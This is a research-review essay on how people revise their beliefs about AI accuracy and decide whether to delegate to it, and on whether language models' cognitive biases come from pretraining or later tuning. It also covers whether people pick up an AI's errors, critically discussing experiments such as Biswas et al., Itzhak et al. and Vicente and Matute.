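*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 American adults worked with a simulated AI. Participants looked for grammatical errors, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures, in random order, with 10 trials of each task. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right in 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time.

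The norm for these beliefs was the beta-binomial model, which treats a starting belief as if it came from earlier observations. If the starting belief is m and it is worth n observations, then after c correct and f wrong answers it should become:

new belief = (n × m + c) / (n + c + f)

Suppose someone thinks an AI has a 0.70 chance of being right, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen it get 7 out of 10 right. The AI then gets only 2 of the next 10 right. That makes 9 out of 20, so their estimate should fall to 0.45. Someone who revises half as much as they should falls only to 0.575.

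Whether a revision is too large or too small depends on n, the number of observations the starting belief is worth. If the starting belief had been worth 40 observations, the correct revised belief would be 30 out of 50, or 0.60, and a fall to 0.575 would be slightly too large. To estimate n, Biswas and colleagues asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Someone whose starting belief of 0.70 is worth ten observations should say 0.73 and 0.64. If it is worth 40, they should say 0.71 and 0.68.

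Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but by about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, a pattern called conservatism. The slope was 0.52 when the researchers used only the most coherent answers to the hypothetical questions, and 0.47 to 0.49 under looser rules for including answers.

The norm came from participants' own predictions, so the result means they revised about half as much as they had implied they would. They may have exaggerated how much they would revise when answering the hypothetical questions, since someone who imagines a mistake pays full attention to it. Each estimate of n also rests on very few answers, and errors in the norm flatten the slope, as they do in tests of language models. Under the strictest rule, fewer than half of the 720 participant-task combinations had usable answers.

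### Beliefs that did not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of the stated beliefs did not change after feedback. The slope was 0.49 across all cases in the analysis, but 0.95 across those in which the stated belief changed.

People may not revise correctly even when they do revise. Selecting only the beliefs that moved removes every case of zero revision, which tends to raise the slope. Suppose someone should revise a belief by 10 points after each of four answers, but makes no revision after three of them and revises by 20 points after the other. Their total revision is half of what it should be, although the one revision they made is twice the required size. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that the higher slope describes the data and does not show near-Bayesian learning.

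A participant who reports the same number again may also have changed their mind slightly, but rounded the change away or not bothered to report it. Rounding cannot hide a large change. For example, a person who rounds to the nearest ten would report 40 or 50 after their belief fell from 70 to 45.

The inaccuracy of participants' final beliefs suggests that much of the shortfall was real. Among participants who changed at least one report, beliefs were on average about 31 points away from the AI's true accuracy at the start of each task and 21 points away at the end. A Bayesian who gave their starting belief the weight of ten observations would have halved the error over ten trials. Participants who never changed a report were about 30 points off at both the start and the end, although the feedback they saw conflicted with their beliefs as much as it did for the other group.

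### Carry-over between tasks

Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. For each additional 10 points of belief at the end of one task, the starting belief in the next was 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 points higher in a simpler regression.

Part of this carry-over may reflect general optimism about AI. Each additional point on a five-point scale of trust in automation was associated with a starting belief 8.4 points higher, but the researchers did not include that scale when they checked for individual differences in carry-over. When they compared each participant only with themselves, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

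That figure is probably too low. It is based on two starting beliefs per person, and someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high belief will tend to end it high too, then start the third at a more normal level. This lowers the estimate even if beliefs do carry over.

The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. When the AI had been 10 percentage points more accurate in the previous task, participants' initial estimates of its accuracy in the next one were 0.9 points higher. A participant who had just seen the AI get 90% right would start about 5 points higher than one who had seen it get 30% right, and general optimism cannot explain this difference. If participants gave their initial belief the weight of ten observations and revised it at half rate, these two would have ended the previous task about 15 points apart, and roughly a third of that gap carried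 over.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. But participants dealt with the same AI throughout, and a system that does well at one task may be better than average at others. How much should carry over depends on how strongly an AI's abilities are correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports clearer evidence of error, since people still expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated after seeing evidence that they were not.

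### What slow revision does to delegation

Suppose the person in the earlier example would get half of the questions right without the AI. They should stop delegating if they estimate the AI's accuracy at 0.45, but they would continue if they estimate it at 0.575, even though the AI has recently been right only 20% of the time. If the AI keeps performing that badly, delegating a question lowers their chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points.

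People's actual decisions depended less sharply on their beliefs than this. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, a belief 10 points higher was associated with about 1.2 times the odds of delegating, and 10 more points of confidence in one's own ability with about 0.86 times the odds. At those rates, someone who delegates 60% of the time at a belief of 0.70 would delegate 54% of the time at 0.575 and 48% at 0.45. Slow revision would then raise delegation by 6 percentage points and reduce overall accuracy by less than 2 points. These are correlations, so changing someone's belief might have a larger or smaller effect.

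In another experiment, reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants used AI recommendations to help them judge whether people were over 21. Those who received extra information later rated the AI's accuracy 4 to 6 points higher, although only the larger difference was statistically significant. But they did not use its recommendations in a meaningfully different way. An overseer's stated belief about an AI is therefore an imperfect guide to how much they will rely on it.

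### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with a total of 2,367 participants, in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make a few mistakes. If people generally revised their beliefs too little, those mistakes should hardly have affected their reliance. In the first study, participants used application data to predict how well business students would do. Some saw the results of 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some saw the results of their own forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay in ten further rounds.

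Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

A large loss of confidence after one error can be reasonable. Suppose someone is 80% sure that an algorithm never errs, and thinks that otherwise it is right 60% of the time. They therefore expect it to be right 92% of the time. One error rules out perfection, so their estimate should drop to 60%. In the beta-binomial model, an initial estimate of 92% with the weight of ten observations would fall only to 84% after the same error. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews earlier research and also mentions inflated initial expectations as a possible cause of aversion to algorithms.

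High expectations of a model explain why people lose confidence in it after it errs better than they explain why people then choose a human instead. Someone who has watched the model outperform a human should usually still prefer the model. The choice may depend on whether people expect the model to improve. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people avoided algorithms that had erred because they assumed that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. That assumption is less reasonable for an AI system that its developer regularly updates than it was for a fixed formula.

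More recent evidence from generative AI shows a milder reaction to errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The auction rules made it best to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

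| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid if the success rate is taken at face value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Four additional failures lowered the average bid by 6 cents. Someone who took the success rate at face value would have lowered their bid by 20 cents, and someone who gave their starting beliefs the weight of ten observations would have lowered it by 10 cents, so the participants' reaction looks conservative. But participants had to write the prompts themselves, and doubts about their own skill may have kept all the bids low. Whether the tool had failed at easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

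The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen an algorithm's errors with people who had seen nothing, while everyone in the diagram experiment saw at least one failure. If the first error causes most of the loss of trust, it would have lowered the bids in all three groups. Adding a group that saw ten successes would help to test this.

### How revision can be both too slow and too fast

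The latest outcome can also strongly affect people's estimates of an AI's reliability, but this effect soon disappears. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each classification, the students saw whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In most conditions, the adviser's reliability changed without warning during the experiment. The students' estimates moved toward the true reliability but lagged behind it, even though the latest outcome had a large effect on them.

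Strickland and colleagues compared several explanations. The one that fitted best overall assumes that a person keeps two running estimates and updates both after every outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong. The slow estimate has a learning rate of around 0.03, and the fast one around 0.35. The person normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold of around 0.30. The table shows an example in which someone starts at 0.90 and sees two errors and then a correct answer.

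| Outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Reported belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Wrong | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The drop to 0.38 is much too large if the adviser's reliability is constant. A belief of 0.90 that carries the weight of 30 observations should fall only to 0.84 after two errors. But the slow estimate reacts too little to a lasting change. If the adviser's true reliability drops from 90% to 50%, the slow estimate will still average about 0.72 after 20 more outcomes. The same person can therefore overreact to a brief run of errors and then take too long to accept that the adviser has become worse.

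Giving recent outcomes extra weight is partly justified when reliability can change. However, the students also weighted the latest outcome heavily in the one condition where reliability stayed constant, as shown by a fast learning rate of 0.44. They had no way of knowing beforehand that reliability would not change.

No single rule described how everyone revised their beliefs. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, the beta-binomial model fitted best for at most 9% in any condition, while a model with no learning fitted best for 7% to 47%. Biswas and colleagues compared 18 rules on their own data, and the rule with no revision fitted best most often. Ten trials per task were too few to distinguish most of the other rules reliably.

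People may also learn at different rates from an AI's successes and failures. *Learning to Trust* (2026) examined how people learn about an AI that states its confidence. When the AI was underconfident, the learning rate for participants' general trust in it was 0.51 after correct answers and 0.14 after wrong ones. The study attributes such differences to how informative each outcome was, so learning more from one than the other is not necessarily a bias.

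### Experts' forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI progress also have to revise their beliefs as new results arrive, and they have often been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts in November and December 2025 for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

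The jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages. A reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time. But the experts were forecasting the best score by any model, so they should have allowed for a lucky result.

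Other forecasts have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were about right on the benchmarks RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close on OSWorld and SWE-Bench Verified, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, using 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general.

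Early tallies of forecast errors also tend to make forecasts of AI progress look too low. A record score can only rise, so a single result in January can show that a forecast for the year was too low, but no one can confirm that a forecast was too high until the year ends.

A forecast can be too low even if the forecaster revised it correctly, so a genuine underestimate does not by itself show conservative updating. Suppose two experts both predict 14%. The first had previously said 5%, and the evidence since then justified a rise to 14%. The second had said 10%, and the evidence justified a rise to 30%. Only the second revised too little. The first started too low, perhaps because they had misjudged how hard the problems were.

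Many underestimates at the same time are weaker evidence than they seem, because they can share a cause. A single unexpected advance in training methods can raise scores on five benchmarks and make forecasts for all five too low. The Cybench forecasts may have had a different problem. Epoch AI found that some of the forecasters who explained their reasoning had not extrapolated the existing trend. They may have given past results too little weight, or they may have expected the trend to end.

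Testing whether people revise their forecasts enough requires repeated forecasts from the same people. If they revise too little, an upward revision will tend to be followed by another, and outcomes will tend to exceed the new forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first repeat of a question from the institute's first survey, in the summer of 2025. Two surveys give only one revision per person, so a third survey, or the outcome itself, would be needed to see whether revisions continue in the same direction. The panelists also all read much the same news, so the test would need many questions and several years to distinguish slow revision from a run of surprises.

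## Whether models inherit their biases from human text or from later training

People and language models make several of the same errors, including anchoring, recency bias and conservatism. Models may learn these errors from human text, but later training also changes how they answer, and some biases may be accidents.

### What each explanation predicts

Pretraining text and the example answers in instruction data may both contain biased judgements that a model learns to imitate. Human feedback could also reward biased answers, because it trains a model to respond in ways that people prefer. Alur and colleagues suspected that this training causes hedging. Chance also affects a model's biases, since a random seed (the number that starts a computer's random choices) determines the order in which the model sees its training examples.

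| Source of the bias | When it should appear | Which models should share it |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | During pretraining | Models that learned from similar text |
| Instruction data | During instruction tuning | Models with the same instruction data |
| Human feedback | During training on people's preferences | Models trained on similar preferences |
| Chance | At any stage | None consistently, since it varies between repeats of the same training |

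These sources can combine. Pretraining might leave a tendency that shows only after instruction tuning has taught the model to answer questions.

### Swapping the instruction data

Developers usually tune a pretrained model on one main set of instruction data, so a difference between two finished models could come from either the pretraining or the instruction data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two by swapping the instruction data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B (2024) and T5-11B (2020). OLMo's usual instruction data is Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5's is Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks.

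The researchers trained both models on both datasets. If the instruction data determine a bias, the two models trained on Flan should resemble each other, and so should the two trained on Tulu-2. If pretraining determines it, each model should keep its bias whichever dataset it is trained on.

They trained each combination with three random seeds, for twelve models in total, and tested every model for 32 biases. Thirty came from Malberg and colleagues' set of control and treatment prompts. The other two were the certainty effect (preferring a certain outcome to an uncertain one of higher value) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable). Scores run from −1 to 1, where positive means the model shows the same bias as humans and negative means it shows the opposite bias.

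Chance noticeably affected the scores. Three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 with different random seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Averaging over the seeds helped, but the averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the original developers' released versions, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

To compare overall patterns, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer than models with different pretraining, while the difference for instruction data was only about 4%. Grouping models by pretraining was significantly better than grouping them at random, but grouping by instruction data was not. In a more detailed comparison of 6,000 scores for individual scenarios, both groupings beat chance, and grouping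 by pretraining again fitted better.

Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six models that other groups had built from the 2023 models Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Pretraining had the larger effect, but a difference of 11% still leaves much variation among models with the same pretraining, some of it due to chance.

The results for individual biases are more mixed. The table shows averages over the three seeds.

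| Pretrained model | Instruction data | Anchoring | Conservatism | Belief bias, valid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.23 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Anchoring depended more on the pretrained model, while conservatism depended more on the instruction data. Both differences are only about twice their standard errors, and with 32 biases some differences of that size will arise by chance. The result for belief bias is clearer, because all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones.

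Yet neither model showed much belief bias before instruction tuning (OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03). Tuning brought the bias out, and the pretrained model determined its direction.

### Pretraining involves more than human text

A bias that stays with the pretrained model does not necessarily come from human text. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and the swap could not separate the effects of those differences from the effects of the text. OLMo's belief bias was in the opposite direction to people's, so simple imitation does not explain it.

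The analysis of distances would also miss a bias that both models had learned from people. If every model had an anchoring score of 0.2, anchoring would not affect the distance between any two of them. The method explains differences between models, but the claim that models inherit human biases is largely about what they have in common.

Pretraining data can include text written by earlier models. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. A bias in the pretrained Qwen2.5 could therefore come from an earlier model's post-training.

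The twelve models were also weak by current standards, answering only about half the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The main experiment involved no human feedback, so it provides no evidence about whether such feedback is a source of bias.

### Biases that change after pretraining

Instruction tuning had a much larger effect on another kind of error. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* tested whether misleading cues, such as a suggested answer, made models give wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer correctly. This almost never happened with pretrained models. In a comparison of successive training stages, the rate rose from 5.3% before instruction tuning to 57.7% after it. The pretrained models' activations already contained a weak trace of the tendency, which later training amplified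 three- to fivefold.

The source may therefore vary from one bias to another. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) examined Olmo-3-7B-SFT, an instruction-tuned model. Biases that survived rewording of the question more often matched an answer the pretrained model already preferred, while less robust biases more often came from the tuning. Later training can also reduce a bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites research in which intuitive biases of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

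Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, compared models before and after post-training on a signed measure. For each of 60 scenarios, they asked a model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. They then calculated:

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

If a model gives an exam candidate a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of not passing, the skew is +10. The researchers call a positive skew optimism and a negative one pessimism.

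Those names are misleading. The formula equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so the skew measures a lean toward "yes" or "no" rather than an expectation of success or failure. A model that gives a candidate a 50% chance of passing and a 60% chance of not passing also has a skew of +10, even though it rates failure as more likely. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, had a skew of +13.1 and on average gave both good and bad outcomes more than a 50% chance.

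Fourteen of the 16 models in the main comparison had a positive skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. The skew disappeared when the prompt stated the probability.

The next table compares the pretrained and post-trained versions of eleven other models.

| Model | Skew before post-training | Skew after | Change |
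|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
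| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the skew in every Qwen model and raised it in every Llama model. Each base model shares its pretraining with its post-trained version, so something in the later training must have changed the answers. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the sign of the bias, but the sign changed in only six of the eleven pairs.

The scores before post-training are also hard to interpret. A pretrained model has not learned to answer questions reliably, and one that replied "33" to everything would have a skew of −34 without judging any scenario. Only 58% to 63% of the answers from the pretrained versions of the two largest Llama models were readable, and only 11% of those from pretrained Mistral.

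The skew also depends on the form of the question. In a small pilot with seven models, it was positive in all seven when they rated the significance of opportunities and risks, but negative in six when they rated how strongly they recommended acting or not acting. The benchmark has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether people have the same skew.

Post-training usually includes both instruction data and feedback, so these pairs do not isolate the effect of feedback. The feedback stage can also carry biases from pretraining. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words related to agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion, or connection with others. The study traced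 both preferences to the pretrained models.

### Questions about preferences and beliefs

Bini and colleagues suggested human feedback as an explanation for a different pattern. Besides the autoregressive task, they gave 12 models released from 2022 to 2024 a set of 16 questions from psychology, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. Each model answered every question 100 times. They classed each answer as rational, human-like (the common human error) or other.

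One preference question has two parts. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Counting the money already received, both parts offer a choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first part and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so every time, whereas Llama 3 70B made the same choice in both parts every time.

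Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the newer but smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

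| Comparison across the four model families | Human-like answers about preferences | Rational answers about beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Newer compared with older models | +27 points | +41 points |
| Larger compared with smaller models | +22 points (not significant) | +24 points |

These differences depend on few questions. The preference results rest mainly on six, because the models often gave the same answer all 100 times.

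An investment task supports the trend less clearly. People invest more in a share when the most eye-catching returns on its price chart are good. Among the larger models, only Claude 3 Opus leaned in that direction. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned slightly the other way, though less than their smaller counterparts.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that advanced models' preferences became more human-like partly because those models rely increasingly on human feedback. They attribute these models' more rational beliefs partly to larger training datasets and more computing power. They did not test either idea. All 12 models had been trained on human feedback, so the study could not compare them with models trained without it.

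Human text could also explain both trends. The questions come from well-known psychology papers, and a larger model may have memorized more of what people have written about them. Those writers explain the correct answers to questions about beliefs, but for questions about preferences they often describe what most people choose. A model that reproduced their writing could therefore become more rational about beliefs and more human-like about preferences without any feedback.

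One attempt to correct the models fits this explanation. Bini and colleagues told them to act as rational investors, gave them a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings on human errors and warned them to avoid those errors. On three related questions, rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points and human-like ones rose by about 20, compared with only telling the models to act as rational investors. The researchers again suspect that the models were given too much information, but the models may also have repeated the choices that the summary described.

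### Comparing human and model forecasting errors

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, claims more directly that models inherit human biases. His third study compared the average signed errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with those of Metaculus forecasters. The human errors came from questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few forecasters could have consulted a language model.

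| Topic | Questions before ChatGPT | Average model error (points) | Average human error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 | +7.9 | +0.1 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | +7.4 | +6.8 |
| Health | 34 | +12.1 | −1.6 |
| Society | 31 | +16.7 | +13.3 |
| Technology | 16 | +24.9 | +25.0 |

The correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.87, which Spiro interprets as evidence that models inherited human biases from their training data. But the correlation is based on only five topics, with a p-value of 0.053 and an approximate 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.99. Without the technology topic, which had the fewest questions, it falls to about 0.55.

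Chance could also make the two sets of errors similar, because both are measured against the outcomes of largely the same questions. Suppose the evidence justified a 40% chance for each of the 16 technology questions, but only three of the events happened. If people and models all correctly said 40%, both groups would have an average error of about +21 points, even though neither was biased.

A researcher could remove this problem by randomly splitting the questions within each topic into two halves, then calculating the human errors from one half and the model errors from the other. An unusual run of outcomes could then not affect both.

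For questions that resolved after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28, with only 6 to 19 questions per topic. The change was not statistically significant, and Spiro calls the analysis suggestive. His other two studies concern agreement among models and the models' influence on people.

### Why resemblance does not show inheritance

Even a strong resemblance would not show that people and models make an error in the same way. Suppose each person in a study moves a fifth of the way toward an anchor, while a model repeats the anchor in one in five answers and ignores it in the rest. Both have an average anchoring index of 0.2, but discarding the answers that repeat the anchor would correct only the model. In the autoregressive task, describing the process to the models increased their bias but did not change people's, which also suggests different mechanisms.

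A model can share an error with people without having learned it from human text. For example, a simple program trained to forecast only on simulated series with a persistence of 0.6 would, like people, overestimate persistence in series where it is lower. The error would come from a mismatch between its training and the task.

Human text could also give a model a bias that people do not have. If much of the text about a fallacy warns against it, a model might overcorrect and make the opposite error. A negative bias score, like OLMo's on belief bias, therefore does not rule out human text as the source.

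A stronger test would be to pretrain the same architecture on two sets of text that differ only in how often they contain a particular bias. The researcher would repeat the training with several seeds, give all the models the same instruction tuning, and measure the bias before and after. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining models on different text too costly. Smaller models would cost less to pretrain, but they might not understand the questions well enough to show the bias.

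## Whether people take on a model's errors

Bias may also pass from models to people. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation has not necessarily learned the error and may judge correctly again once the AI is gone. To show that people have acquired an AI's error, researchers have to test them later without the AI and compare them with people who never used it.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call the difference between people's unaided performance before and after using an algorithm the skilling effect. Suppose trainees working alone miss 10% of a certain kind of fracture. They miss 30% when they use an AI that always overlooks it, and 18% after they lose the AI. Relying on the AI added 20 percentage points to their miss rate, and the skilling effect is the 8 points that remained afterwards. Wang and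 Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use.

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, simulated AI recommendations strongly pulled people's choices toward or away from gender stereotypes, and a replication with larger groups confirmed this. But participants made those choices with the recommendations available, so even this very large effect may only show that they relied on the recommendations.

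### Errors that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran the first experiments designed to test for acquired errors. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of 2,500 dark and light cells. In one version of the instructions, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark. The researchers wrote the "AI" labels themselves and made them correct for every kind of image except those with 40% dark cells, which they always labelled positive.

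In the second experiment, 100 people recruited online classified 60 images with these labels and 99 classified them without the labels. Both groups then classified 25 images without help. In the third experiment, 98 people worked with the AI first and then alone, while 99 did the reverse.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) later repeated the test with 243 people. One group had the AI, another had it after reading a warning that AI can make mistakes, and a third never had it. This time the AI was always wrong about images with 60% dark cells.

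The table shows how often participants misclassified the images that the AI got wrong. The last column is the share of the extra errors that remained without the AI.

| Experiment | With the AI | Comparison group | After losing the AI | Comparison group | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 35% | 6% | 18% | 5% | 45% |
| 2023, third | 37% | 7% | 33% | 7% | 87% |
| 2026, third, no warning | 35% | 4% | 24% | 6% | 58% |
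| 2026, third, warning | 32% | 4% | 15% | 6% | 32% |

In the third experiment of 2023, the comparison group had the AI's help during the second phase, so the table uses the group's unaided error rate from the first phase for both comparisons.

People who had used the AI without a warning made significantly more of its errors afterwards in all three experiments. The averages probably combine a minority who repeated the error often with a majority who rarely did. In the second experiment of 2023, people's error rates after losing the AI had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. If everyone had had the same 18% chance of misclassifying each of the five images, the standard deviation would have been about 17 points.

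Noticing that the AI made mistakes did not always stop people from taking on its errors. In the third experiment of 2023, 81% of participants said they had noticed some mistakes. If the two groups noticed mistakes about equally often, the other 19% could not alone account for the 33% error rate, even if they had misclassified every such image.

### What people learned

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the remaining errors. People may have needed time to start examining the images carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. If they only needed time, their errors should have fallen as they continued alone. In the third experiment of 2023, the error rate in the unaided phase did not change significantly between the first five and the last five of these images, which favours the second explanation.

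*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that the AI's error amounts to a shifted decision threshold. The instructions set the threshold at 50% dark cells, while the AI's labels fit any threshold between 30% and 40%. Someone who had learned the AI's threshold would also label an image with equal numbers of dark and light cells as positive.

The unaided phases included such images, which have no correct answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 58% of them in the direction of its error, compared with 43% in the other group. The figures in the third experiment were 74% and 53%. Vicente and Matute say that people generalised the AI's bias to new cases, but a single shifted threshold would explain both results.

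Participants had some reason to learn from the AI. After a short practice phase, they never found out which answers were correct, so the AI's labels were the closest thing they had to feedback. A person who saw slightly more light cells might conclude that they had misjudged the image if an AI that was usually right labelled it differently. But the images were easy enough that people without the AI misclassified only about 6% of them.

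Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, found the same effect in a test of 86 medical students on a similar task. Those who had used the AI made more of its errors, both while using it and afterwards. The task is still far from clinical work. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute told Scientific American that the premise of the 2023 study was "not consistent with medical imaging".

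None of these experiments shows how long an acquired error lasts. The unaided phase followed the assisted one directly, and the online sessions of the 2026 study took only about 14 minutes in total.

### Whether a warning helps

The 2026 study mainly tested warnings. In its first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither. When they later worked without the AI, those told about the wrong recommendations misclassified 7% of the critical images, compared with 13% for those told about the correct ones and 19% for those told neither. This order is consistent with the idea that drawing attention to errors helps, but the differences in this phase were not statistically significant.

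In the second experiment, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. After losing the AI, they misclassified about 14% of the critical images, while participants who had not read the warning misclassified 28%. The difference between the groups was significant for both phases combined.

The third experiment is harder to interpret. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the acquisition of bias, because the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, and the warned group did not. But the warned group's error rate (15%) was halfway between those of the unwarned group (24%) and the people who had never had the AI (6%), and did not differ significantly from either. These 9-point gaps are too uncertain to show either that warned people acquired the error or that the warning helped.

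The second and third experiments together give stronger evidence. Averaging their results gives a reduction of about 12 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 5 to 18. The warning therefore probably works on this task, although it did not significantly change, in either experiment, how people classified the images with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

Warned participants in the third experiment followed nearly as many wrong labels as the others while the AI was on. If they still took on less of the error, then relying on an AI is partly separate from learning from it. A warned person might accept a label to save effort without treating it as evidence of what a positive sample looks like.

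The experiments could not measure the downside of a warning. Almost everyone classified the other images correctly with or without help, so people who distrusted the AI did not need its advice. In a harder task, a warning might also stop people from learning things that the AI gets right.

### Feedback between people and AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to an AI and then to other people. Fifty participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, although the correct share was 50%. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets of faces as more sad.

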